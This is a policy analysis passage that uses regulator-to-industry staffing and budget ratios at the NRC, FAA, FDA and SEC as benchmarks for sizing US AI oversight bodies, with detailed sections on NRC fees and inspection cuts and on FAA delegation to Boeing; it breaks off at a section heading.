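# Regulator-to-industry resource ratios in nuclear power, aviation, drugs and finance as benchmarks for AI oversight

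## What is a regulator-to-industry resource ratio, and why apply it to AI?

A regulator-to-industry resource ratio is a regulator's staff or budget divided by some measure of the size of the industry it oversees. Examples are budget dollars per thousand dollars of sales and inspectors per factory. Such ratios have become relevant to artificial intelligence because legislators are designing bodies to oversee it, and a new body has no past budget to start from.

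Members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, in July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess risks, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Government staff would have to read those audits and follow up on those incidents, which might take twenty people or two thousand. One way to make a first estimate is to look at four US regulators that already oversee risky or complicated industries.

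- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and many users of radioactive material. It also inspects them, and it stations inspectors permanently at operating power plants.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines, pilots and mechanics, and checks that they keep to the rules. It also runs air traffic control, which takes up most of its workforce, so a ratio for safety oversight has to leave those people out.
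- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines and the riskier medical devices may go on sale, and watches for harm afterwards. Its remit also takes in most food, cosmetics and products that emit radiation.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose their finances, and examines investment advisers, brokers and funds. It also supervises industry-funded bodies that write and enforce rules of their own, known as self-regulatory organizations.

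The choice of these four sectors has some support beyond habit. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues searched the whole US federal government for agencies worth studying as models for AI. They scored each agency on five measures: how many restrictions its rules contain, how many of its staff hold doctorates, how heavily it has fined large companies, how often its rules call for risk assessments, and how often they call for assessments of uncertainty. All four agencies scored in the top 5 percent, though the Environmental Protection Agency came first. None of the measures is a budget or staffing ratio, and the scores were meant to identify case studies, not to endorse any agency's approach.

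### Four ways to do the division

Agencies count their staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, so two half-time employees make one FTE, and a full-time employee who joins halfway through the year counts as half. Contractors are paid from the agency's budget but aren't included in its staff count, so an agency that contracts out its technical testing can look understaffed even though its budget looks normal.

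With that unit, the four ratios are:

- revenue ratio = regulator's annual budget ÷ industry's annual revenue
- workforce ratio = regulator's FTEs ÷ industry's employees
- per-entity ratio = regulator's FTEs ÷ number of supervised entities
- review-hours ratio = staff hours spent on reviews ÷ number of applications reviewed

Each ratio has a weakness. The revenue ratio changes with prices, so if electricity becomes more expensive, the ratio for nuclear power falls even if the regulator has not changed. The workforce ratio depends on whether an airline's baggage handlers or a technology company's advertising staff count as part of the industry. The per-entity ratio can change tenfold depending on whether a "supervised entity" is a company, a reactor or a factory. The review-hours ratio measures the regulator's work most directly, but it is of little use for an agency that mostly inspects and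 investigates.

A hypothetical example shows how much the ratios can differ. Regulators A and B differ only in the industry they oversee. Each has 300 FTEs and a budget of $90 million, and assigns 60 of those FTEs to reviewing applications. A reviewer works 1,800 hours a year after leave and training, so each regulator has 108,000 review hours a year.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
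| Supervised companies | 6 | 1,500 |
| Industry revenue | $180 billion | $9 billion |
| Industry employees | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| Applications per year | 12 | 2,700 |
| Revenue ratio | $0.50 per $1,000 | $10 per $1,000 |
| Workforce ratio | 1 per 200 | 1 per 150 |
| Per-entity ratio | 50 FTEs | 0.2 FTEs |
| Review-hours ratio | 9,000 hours | 40 hours |

A lobbyist for the six companies under Regulator A could correctly complain that there are fifty officials for every company. A critic could correctly reply that the public spends fifty cents on oversight for every thousand dollars the industry earns, a twentieth of the rate for Regulator B's industry. The workforce ratio would be nearly the same for both regulators.

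Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, look much more like the industry under Regulator A. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described the bill's targets as a "handful of companies". Because there are so few firms and so much money, the choice of denominator matters more for AI than for most industries, and anyone who quotes a single ratio should explain why they chose it.

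All four ratios also leave out what companies spend to satisfy the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the main cost of drug-style regulation is the experiments a firm runs before the agency decides, rather than the decision itself. A fairly small regulator can therefore bring about a very large amount of testing if it has the power to demand it. Copying the FDA's ratio without that power would lead to much less testing.

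### Who pays and who decides

Most US agencies need an appropriation, which is the amount Congress lets an agency spend in a year. They need one even if fees later repay the money. The funding can come from taxpayers in general or from the regulated industry, which pays in several ways.

A user fee is a charge on a company for an application, a product or a facility. A 1992 law introduced the user fees that drug companies pay to the FDA. An assessment divides a regulator's costs among the firms it oversees by a set formula. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges each bank mainly according to its assets. Fee recovery is a legal duty, which the NRC has, to collect most of what the regulator spends from its licensees.

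An agency with its own fee income often doesn't control its own budget. Fees on securities trades repay the SEC's appropriation, but Congress still decides how much the SEC can spend, and most of its staff have to stop work when an appropriation lapses. The Comptroller's office, by contrast, can spend the assessments it collects from banks without waiting for an annual appropriation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper on what AI oversight could borrow from the FDA, favours mandatory fees on large AI developers, partly because they would give the regulator stable funding that doesn't depend on political decisions. The SEC's position suggests that fees would not achieve this in the United States unless the law also let the agency spend what it collects. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that fees give companies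 leverage over their own regulator, because the FDA negotiates them with industry for five years at a time and reports back to the companies on how it used the money.

The same two publications differ even on the numerator, the regulator's budget. Ada Lovelace Institute puts the FDA's 2023 budget at around $8 billion, about half of it from fees. AI Now Institute gives $7.2 billion for 2024, an increase of $500 million, which implies $6.7 billion for 2023. It also cites an estimate that fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, though that figure probably covers only the human drugs programme. A requested budget, an enacted appropriation and a total that includes fees are different sums, so a ratio means little unless its user states the fiscal year, the programme and the kind of money.

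### Three uses of a ratio

People use resource ratios to describe existing oversight, to argue that AI oversight is underfunded, and to set a budget. These uses require different amounts of evidence.

Using a ratio to describe regulators' resources requires only correct figures and a sensible denominator. The AI Now Institute compares the FDA's $7.2 billion budget with the $430 million that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had in 2023. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, and has done much of the limited AI regulation in the United States. The FDA's budget is about seventeen times as large, but this comparison has no denominator. Dividing each budget by the size of the industries covered would probably widen the gap, because the FTC polices business conduct across most of the economy.

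Arguing that AI oversight is underfunded also requires a judgment about what funding is reasonable. For example, someone might argue that the government spends only a small fraction as much on oversight per frontier AI developer as it spends on nuclear safety per reactor, although the possible harms are comparable. The comparison of harms is disputable, but the argument does not depend on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) having the right number of staff. If the NRC is understaffed, the case for more AI staff is stronger, and the argument would fail only if the NRC were badly overstaffed.

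The case that AI oversight is underfunded can also be made without comparing it to an older regulator. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compares American funding for a government AI safety institute with other countries' pledges and with private investment in AI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI action plan. The centre had $15 million, a shortfall measured against its own duties rather than against nuclear or drug regulation.

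Using the ratio to set a budget is much more demanding. Suppose a legislature applies Regulator A's fifty cents per thousand dollars to an AI industry with $100 billion in revenue, which gives a budget of $50 million. If Regulator A has been skipping half its inspections because it has too few staff, the new budget will build in the same shortage. If a third of Regulator A's staff process forms that nobody reads, the new budget will include money for that too. Only this use of the ratio requires showing that the older regulator is adequately resourced, which takes evidence about how well it performs, and that evidence is much harder to find than a budget table.

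### Calls for an "FDA for AI"

Proposals to model AI oversight on an existing regulator are about a decade old, and the FDA has been the most popular model. AI Now Institute traces them back to 2017, around the time of Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms". Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, and that the FDA's past crises offered lessons worth learning before similar crises occurred in software. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later called for drug-style trials of algorithms, with different levels of scrutiny for different kinds of code.

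In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked in congressional testimony that year for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" covering large-scale deployment. Markus Anderljung and colleagues also proposed government licences for deploying frontier models in 2023, noting that licensing is normal in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing would lead to technological stagnation.

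Supporters of an FDA for AI became more cautious as they studied the idea. AI Now Institute convened experts on drugs and on AI to ask whether the country needed one, and many answered "No, at least not in that exact form". They thought the FDA's methods would fit particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. To clarify what people were asking for, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They complain that the public debate had so far relied mostly on "vague metaphors".

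In 2026 the US government considered the proposal and then backed away from it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in May that the administration was studying an order that would require new models to be proven safe before release, as drugs are. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected that bureaucratic approval had already held back promising medicines. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary evaluation process and stated that it did not create a licensing regime, although a July commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) questioned how voluntary the process was. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, then ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

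By September the United States was urging other governments to join it in rejecting an FDA-style approval system for AI. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, telling other G20 members that such a system would be "a disaster for us". Sacks said drugs and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. In October, however, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, called for an FDA-style system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

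Nearly all of this argument has been about who has the power to block a model, at what stage and on what evidence. Funding has had far less attention. *Safe before sale* is the clearest exception. In it, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that any AI regulator get funding at least comparable to that of regulators in fields such as civil nuclear power, civil aviation and medicines. As a guide, it cites the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which had around £90 million and about 700 staff. It adds that an EU agency should have resources well above these levels, because the EU is more than six times the size of the UK.

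This is the most demanding use of a ratio, and the ratio here is rough. The figures are budget levels, and the only denominator available is the size of the country, not the size of the AI industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute also offers no evidence that either British regulator is adequately funded. Its recommendation covers a very wide range of fields, including medicines. The paper's figure for the FDA is more than forty times the Civil Aviation Authority's revenue, though the FDA serves a much bigger country and also oversees food. A finance ministry that followed the recommendation literally could therefore justify a budget of £90 million or several billion.

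## How many staff and dollars does the NRC spend on each reactor, and who pays?

In fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the NRC budgeted about $7.2 million and thirteen mission-direct staff for each of the 95 operating power reactors in the US. The agency uses "mission-direct" for staff who do work such as licensing and inspection, not for managers or support staff. Reactor owners pay most of this cost. The law requires the NRC to set its fees by public rule, and the agency publishes its calculations each year, so anyone can check these figures and see what they exclude.

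### From the budget to the fees

Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for 2026, $27.4 million more than in 2025. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) first subtracts $152.6 million that the law excludes from fees and taxpayers cover instead. The excluded items include help for and oversight of states that regulate radioactive materials themselves ($24.9 million), groundwork for licensing advanced reactors ($19.2 million), homeland security work ($14.4 million) and an exemption for non-profit educational institutions ($13.7 million).

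That leaves about $819 million, or 84 percent of the budget, for the NRC to collect through two charges:

- Service fees bring in $188.2 million. The NRC bills applicants and licensees by the hour for work on their own case, including inspections of their own plant.
- Annual fees bring in $630.6 million. These are flat charges for costs that the NRC can't bill to one company, such as research and rule-writing.

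Congress made the NRC recover 33 percent of its budget in 1987, at least 45 percent in the next two years and about 100 percent from 1991, then lowered the requirement to 90 percent by 2005. In 2018 it passed the current law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which requires the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget after the exclusions.

The law fixes the total the NRC collects in fees, so when service fees fall, annual fees rise. The NRC expected $17 million less in service fees in 2026 than in 2025, partly because its staff needed fewer hours to review licence renewals. Annual fees went up by $27 million. Quicker reviews therefore save applicants money, but owners of running plants pay the difference unless Congress also cuts the budget.

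The NRC still depends on the appropriations process despite its fee income. The NRC says it left some of that year's reactor inspections unfinished when government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025.

### What an hour of the NRC's time costs

The NRC sets its hourly rate to cover the full cost of a review, except for contractor costs, which it generally bills separately. It adds the pay of mission-direct staff to the cost of supporting them, then divides the total by the hours those staff spend on mission work.

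| | FY 2025 | FY 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-direct salaries and benefits | $380.5 million | $361.3 million |
| Supervisors, assistants, travel and training | $121.5 million | $115.3 million |
| Agency support | $313.8 million | $312.3 million |
| Total | $815.8 million | $788.9 million |
| Mission-direct FTEs | 1,703.3 | 1,582.1 |
| Mission hours per FTE | 1,507 | 1,481 |
| Hourly rate | $318 | $337 |

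For 2026 the calculation is $788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 × 1,481), which comes to $337 an hour. The 1,481 is the number of hours a year that an employee is assumed to spend on mission work, out of 2,087 paid hours. The NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* base it on time records for 2022 to 2024, in which staff charged 71 percent of their hours to mission work and the rest to leave, holidays, training and administration.

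Overhead makes up 54 percent of the rate. Of each $337, about $154 pays the person doing the work, $49 pays for supervisors, assistants, travel and training, and $133 goes to agency support. Agency support covers the commissioners' offices, computing, human resources, rent and the inspector general, and more than half of it isn't salaries. Some overhead is hard to avoid, since inspectors have to travel to plants. With overhead included, a mission-direct employee who receives $228,000 in pay and benefits costs about $499,000. On these figures, a legislature that budgeted for a new regulator based on reviewers' pay alone would provide less than half of what the agency needed.

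The rate rose by 6 percent because staff hours fell faster than costs. The 2026 budget assumed 121 fewer mission-direct FTEs, mostly because of voluntary departures, including those under the Deferred Resignation Program, through which the Trump administration paid federal employees to leave. The costs in the calculation fell by 3.3 percent, but the hours fell by 8.7 percent. If the hours had stayed at their 2025 level, the same costs would have produced a rate of about $307. One company asked why agency support costs had hardly changed when the agency had fewer people. The NRC replied that it still had to maintain its buildings, computer systems and security.

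### Dollars and staff per reactor

The NRC divides its budget among classes of licensee, and operating power reactors account for $682.4 million, or $7.18 million for each of the 95 reactors. To set the annual fee, the agency subtracts the $158.6 million it expects in service fees from this class and adds $3.8 million in small adjustments, mainly for radioactive waste and transport. It divides the resulting $527.6 million equally among the reactors, so each pays $5.554 million. A separate charge of $325,000 for spent fuel and decommissioning brings the bill to $5.879 million.

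Because operating reactors split the cost equally, each one's fee depends on how many there are. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status in 2025, which lowered the fee for the others. If one of the 95 reactors closed and the budget stayed the same, each of the others would pay about $59,000 more. Under the 2018 law, the annual fee for an operating reactor should not exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is now $6.537 million.

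The $7.18 million per reactor is a better measure than $10.2 million, which is the NRC's whole budget divided by 95. The whole budget also pays for overseeing fuel factories, waste and about 2,200 users of radioactive materials, such as hospitals and industrial radiographers. But $7.18 million probably still overstates what the NRC spends on supervising a running plant. The operating-reactor class has included some work on new designs, such as the review of NuScale's small modular reactor that ended in 2025, and it also includes part of the cost of an office relocation.

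The NRC's reactor safety programme has 1,236.6 mission-direct FTEs in the 2026 budget, or 13.0 per operating reactor, down from 14.2 in 2025. This count, too, covers both existing reactors and applications for new ones. In the work papers, about 13 percent of the programme's managers and support staff are assigned to new reactors. If mission-direct staff split the same way, about eleven of the thirteen FTEs per reactor work on existing plants. Including the programme's managers and support staff would add nearly four people per reactor, not counting staff in the agency's central offices.

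### Resident inspectors and inspection hours

A few of those people are resident inspectors, who work at the plant itself. The NRC keeps at least two at every operating plant, so a plant with two reactors has about one for each. Of all the parts of nuclear oversight, resident inspectors most resemble the proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, gives three reasons for keeping them on site: they observe the plant daily, respond quickly to events and catch emerging problems early. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security.

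Every plant gets a standard set of checks called the baseline inspection programme, and plants with problems get more. King, who runs the NRC's staff, put the baseline at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. At $337 an hour, that costs about $678,000, or less than 5 percent of the $14.4 million that the NRC budgets for two reactors. The hours don't include preparation or report-writing. Even with those included, most of the per-reactor budget pays for other things, including licensing, research, rule-writing and overhead.

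In February 2026 King proposed the largest change to the programme since it began in 2000. Together with earlier changes, it would cut the annual hours at a typical plant by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). The commissioners approved revisions on 25 March in a memo from Herrera to King (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The agency had already begun reducing hours in 2025 by telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items under each procedure instead of a mid-range number (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

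King's case is based on 25 years of plant data. Events that could have led to serious damage fell by about 60 percent, and emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. In the NRC's ratings for 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC argued that strong performance lets inspectors concentrate on the areas that matter most, and that under the changes inspectors would no longer ask plants for the same information twice.

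Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for much of the plan but disputed parts of the reasoning. In the written vote, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell objected that King's comparison of 2,165 hours in 2000 with 2,012 now made inspection look steadier than it had been. Baseline hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. Crowell also insisted on keeping a yearly engineering inspection and opposed further cuts to it without a thorough review. The commissioners instead moved the 175-hour engineering team inspection to once every three years, which the NRC counts as a reduction of about 117 hours a year.

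The data only partly support King. Plants became safer while inspectors spent roughly 2,000 to 2,400 hours a year at each site, so the data don't show that 1,245 hours would have been enough. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by the local television station KEYT. Any harm from the cut will also be harder to detect in inspection reports, because the same reform raised the threshold for recording a problem. Crowell asked the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use to judge the effects.

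The reform barely changes the resource ratio. Cutting 773 inspection hours per site at $337 an hour saves about $260,000, or under 2 percent of the budget for two reactors. A country that matched the NRC's $7.2 million per reactor could therefore end up with either the old inspection programme or the new one.

In April the commissioners also decided that the NRC would stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards. By 2028 the plants will run these drills while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

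### Do fees and slow reviews deter new reactors?

Critics of the NRC have long argued that companies with new designs face an open-ended bill. Applicants pay by the hour, so a slow review raises their fees as well as delaying their projects. Congress and the White House have responded with three measures since 2018.

The 2018 law set the fee rules and also made the NRC publish schedules for its reviews and report certain delays. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 removed overhead from the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants, starting in October 2025. The NRC calculates the reduced rate by dividing $282.8 million in reactor safety pay by the hours of 1,236.6 full-time-equivalent staff, at 1,481 hours each. This gives $154 an hour, less than half the normal rate. Taxpayers cover the overhead, at a cost of $19.4 million in 2026.

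Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, went further. It directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines of 18 months to decide whether a new reactor can be built and operated, and 12 months to decide whether an existing one can keep operating. It also called for fee caps to enforce the deadlines. The NRC introduced the caps first, from 1 October 2026, and left the deadlines to a later rule.

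The caps show how much work the NRC thinks a review should take. The agency built each cap from staff hours and contractor costs, and published one version at $337 an hour and another at $154. For a combined licence, which lets a company both build and operate a reactor, the caps are $30.145 million and $14.590 million when the application relies on no earlier approvals. Dividing the $15.555 million gap by the $183 difference in rates gives 85,000 staff hours, which leaves $1.5 million in each cap for contractors. The same method works for other applications.

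| Application | Cap at $337 an hour | Cap at $154 an hour | Implied staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined licence, no earlier approvals | $30.1 million | $14.6 million | 85,000 |
| Combined licence, site and design already approved | $15.0 million | $7.7 million | 40,000 |
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million | 45,500 |
| Operating licence | $21.7 million | $10.7 million | 60,000 |

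At 1,481 hours per FTE, 85,000 hours is 57 years of one person's work. Finishing it in 18 months would take a team of about 38. These hours are upper limits, and the NRC will set a lower cap where an application looks simpler. They are based partly on efficiencies the agency expects but hasn't yet achieved, so they don't show how long past reviews took.

Fees on this scale are more likely to deter small projects than large ones. The full $30 million would add 0.3 percent to the cost of a $10 billion plant. For a start-up planning a $100 million reactor, even the reduced cap would add nearly 15 percent, before the company had sold any electricity. Companies complained to the NRC that the caps did not distinguish between very small reactors and large ones, and the agency replied that it expected to set lower caps case by case. In an announcement quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026), the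 NRC described the changes as "reducing financial hurdles" for new companies. In its economic analysis, however, the agency predicted that the fees would not cause any change in companies entering or leaving the market, and said only that the caps might encourage more applications.

Delay may well matter more than fees, since a company has to keep paying its staff and lenders while it waits. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June that AI tools were shortening licensing reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If such gains last, the hours in the table will soon be too high to guide any regulator, including one for AI.

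Some commenters worried that under the caps, staff might avoid work that could exceed a cap, and applicants might answer questions slowly once the NRC could no longer bill for the extra time. The NRC disagreed, arguing that the caps would push its teams to find the important safety issues early. It can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a substantial delay or extra cost that a diligent applicant could have avoided and that the NRC didn't cause. If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, the NRC will finish it without charging the extra cost to the applicant or other licensees, which probably leaves taxpayers to pay.

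### Fewer staff and more applications

Crowell's broader objection to the reforms in 2026 was that the NRC might again neglect running plants while it licensed new ones. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, investigators found that the agency had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants and had neglected those already running. Crowell argued that a serious event at an existing plant would also halt the licensing of new ones. The thirteen staff per reactor include people who may spend the year on designs that nobody has built, so the ratio may overstate how many work on running plants.

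The agency is also losing people. It had 2,885 employees on 19 January 2025, excluding the inspector general's office, according to the NRC's reply to senators, *August Senate EPW Request*. In May 2026 Crowell told a Senate hearing that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (Bloomberg Law, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). That would leave about 2,430. The agency's 2026 budget request assumed about 2,720 FTEs, also excluding that office. Headcount and FTEs aren't quite the same, but a gap of nearly 300 suggests that the actual number of staff per reactor is below the thirteen in the budget.

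These losses affect some jobs more than others. Seven resident inspectors' offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing in 2025, though the NRC described this as an improvement on earlier years. Crowell was more concerned about expertise, and warned that inspectors and licensing reviewers couldn't easily do each other's jobs after just a short course.

The reforms take staff time. A letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, counted 27 sets of new rules under the executive order. It asked how many hours each had taken and how much of the cost the agency was passing on to hospitals and other licensees through annual fees.

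Money is not the main obstacle to rebuilding the NRC's workforce. The ADVANCE Act gave the agency power to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that by July the NRC had used only the bonus power, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000. NRC officials said they first needed to work out which staff the agency had and which it lacked. They are building a planning tool to do this, but after several delays they don't expect to finish it until the last three months of 2026. Until then, the NRC's staffing figures show how many people it budgeted for, and it has no completed assessment of how many it needs.

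## How much of aviation safety oversight does the FAA do itself?

The FAA has about 7,500 people working on aviation safety, at a cost of $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2026. It also relies on thousands of people outside the agency to examine pilots, inspect parts and approve designs, and some of them work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they check. A ratio based on the FAA's own staff therefore leaves out much of the checking, but one that includes manufacturers' employees counts people whose pay is controlled by the company they check.

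### Separating safety from air traffic control

Congress gave the FAA $22.6 billion in regular funding for 2026, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. Most of it pays for air traffic control, airports and equipment. The Aviation Safety organization, the part of the agency that certifies and inspects, received $1.80 billion, or 8 percent, and the FAA has asked for $1.84 billion for it for 2027. Using the agency's whole budget in a regulator-to-industry ratio would overstate safety oversight more than twelvefold.

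The $1.80 billion isn't directly comparable with the NRC's figures because it leaves out the FAA's central finance, computing and legal offices, which are budgeted separately, whereas the NRC's cost per reactor includes overhead. This partly explains why the Aviation Safety organization costs about $241,000 per employee, against $499,000 for each mission-direct employee at the NRC. Another reason is that the FAA figure averages in support staff.

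The FAA's aviation safety organization had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the agency's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* lists 4,086 inspectors and 728 engineers, together 64 percent of the total. Inspectors check airlines, repair stations, pilots and factories. Engineers evaluate the designs of aircraft and engines. Most of the others do medical, technical or administrative work.

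These 4,814 inspectors and engineers oversee 7,066 air operators, 1,312 manufacturers and 6,693 "air agencies", such as repair stations and flight schools. That is about one for every three certificate holders, compared with thirteen NRC staff for every reactor. But certificate holders vary widely in size, and this average counts a small repair shop the same as Boeing. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the FAA had 1,616 front-line inspectors for general aviation, which is mostly private and small-scale flying, 980 for airlines, and 57 for the factories that make large transport aircraft.

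The FAA forecasts its staffing needs by multiplying the average time each activity takes by the number of activities it expects. This assumes inspectors already spend the right amount of time on each one. If they are rushing audits today, the forecast will also allow too little time for audits over the next ten years.

### How delegation works

US law lets the FAA delegate some of its work to outsiders, because its employees can't oversee every part of such a large industry. At the end of 2025, these included 8,452 individual designees, 2,320 of them in aerospace medicine, the field that covers pilots' medical examinations. A company can also obtain an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of its employees act for the FAA. There were 72 ODAs at the end of 2025. Boeing has held one since 2009, when the FAA introduced the programme to standardize its supervision of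 such companies and reduce its workload.

For a manufacturer, the process has four steps:

1. The FAA grants the authorization and approves a manual that sets out what the company's unit may do and how.
2. The company selects employees, called unit members, to carry out the work. Under a 2020 law, the FAA must approve new unit members at companies that design aircraft or their parts.
3. Unit members check designs, parts or finished aircraft against the FAA's rules, and approve those that comply. Boeing's authorization covers new designs, modifications, major repairs and production.
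4. The FAA supervises the unit. It keeps the power to write and enforce the rules, and it can reserve any task for its own staff or take one back.

The tasks the FAA delegated to Boeing included issuing airworthiness certificates, which an aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took back this task for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022.

The company pays the unit members and manages their careers. In a pilots' forum discussion titled *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA*, Dave Therhino (2020) contrasted this with the FAA's older system of individual engineering designees. FAA staff supervised those engineers directly but had much less contact with Boeing's unit members.

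The selection of engineers has also caused problems. According to Airlinerwatch (2021), the FAA wrote to Boeing in November 2021 that some of the engineers the company had appointed lacked certification experience or didn't know the technical requirements. In many cases, the panel assessing a candidate included the candidate's own manager and mentor.

### Counting Boeing's unit members

In 2020, people following the 737 MAX investigations circulated a ratio of 42 to 1,500, or about one to 36. The 42 were apparently the staff of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's ODA, and the 1,500 were Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA. Another post in a forum discussion where the ratio appeared called the comparison somewhat misleading, because the 1,500 worked across the whole company and many did routine inspections or paperwork that needed little judgment.

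Later estimates of the number of staff in Boeing's unit are lower. American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight* gave 1,400, and AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* gave 1,000 in 2024. Counting delegated staff as part of the regulator's resources greatly raises the regulator-to-industry ratio for Boeing and roughly doubles it for aviation as a whole.

| | FAA staff | Delegated people | Total | Increase |
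|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing oversight office, about 2020 | 42 | 1,500 | 1,542 | 37-fold |
| Large-aircraft factory inspectors (2025) and Boeing's unit (2024) | 57 | 1,000 | 1,057 | 19-fold |
| Whole Aviation Safety organization and individual designees, 2025–26 | 7,477 | 8,452 | 15,929 | 2-fold |

The first two rows count different FAA staff, so they don't show an improvement over time. The figure of 57 covers production inspectors but not the engineers who review designs. The table also counts people, not FTEs, and many designees do this work alongside another job. If each of Boeing's 1,000 unit members spent a fifth of the year on delegated tasks, they would supply 200 FTEs, still more than three times the number of FAA factory inspectors.

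An estimate of how much checking aviation gets should include delegated staff, but a count of officials who are independent of the manufacturer should not. A ratio of FAA staff to aviation's revenue or employment therefore leaves out some of the checking, as would a ratio for AI that excluded private auditors of developers.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered flight-control software called MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false sensor readings.

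In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an existing model. According to a letter from Senator Grassley to the FAA, Boeing had also failed to classify the software as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. House investigators went further and described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing (quoted in Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024).

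Unit members' incentives were another problem. The Inspector General's office concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make unit members independent enough. When the FAA surveyed 32 of them, 35 percent voiced concerns about their independence. That is only about eleven people, but a whistleblower named Kucera described a similar conflict to the Senate Commerce Committee, which involved having to prepare General Electric engines for tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA.

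Staff numbers come up less often in the official findings. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) warned that the FAA had no good way to work out how many people ODA oversight needed. The 2021 audit found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance certification work with supervising the unit. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that the office was "chronically understaffed". Some also alleged that FAA managers had overruled engineers who found designs non-compliant, a problem that hiring more engineers would not have solved.

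### More audits than the rules required

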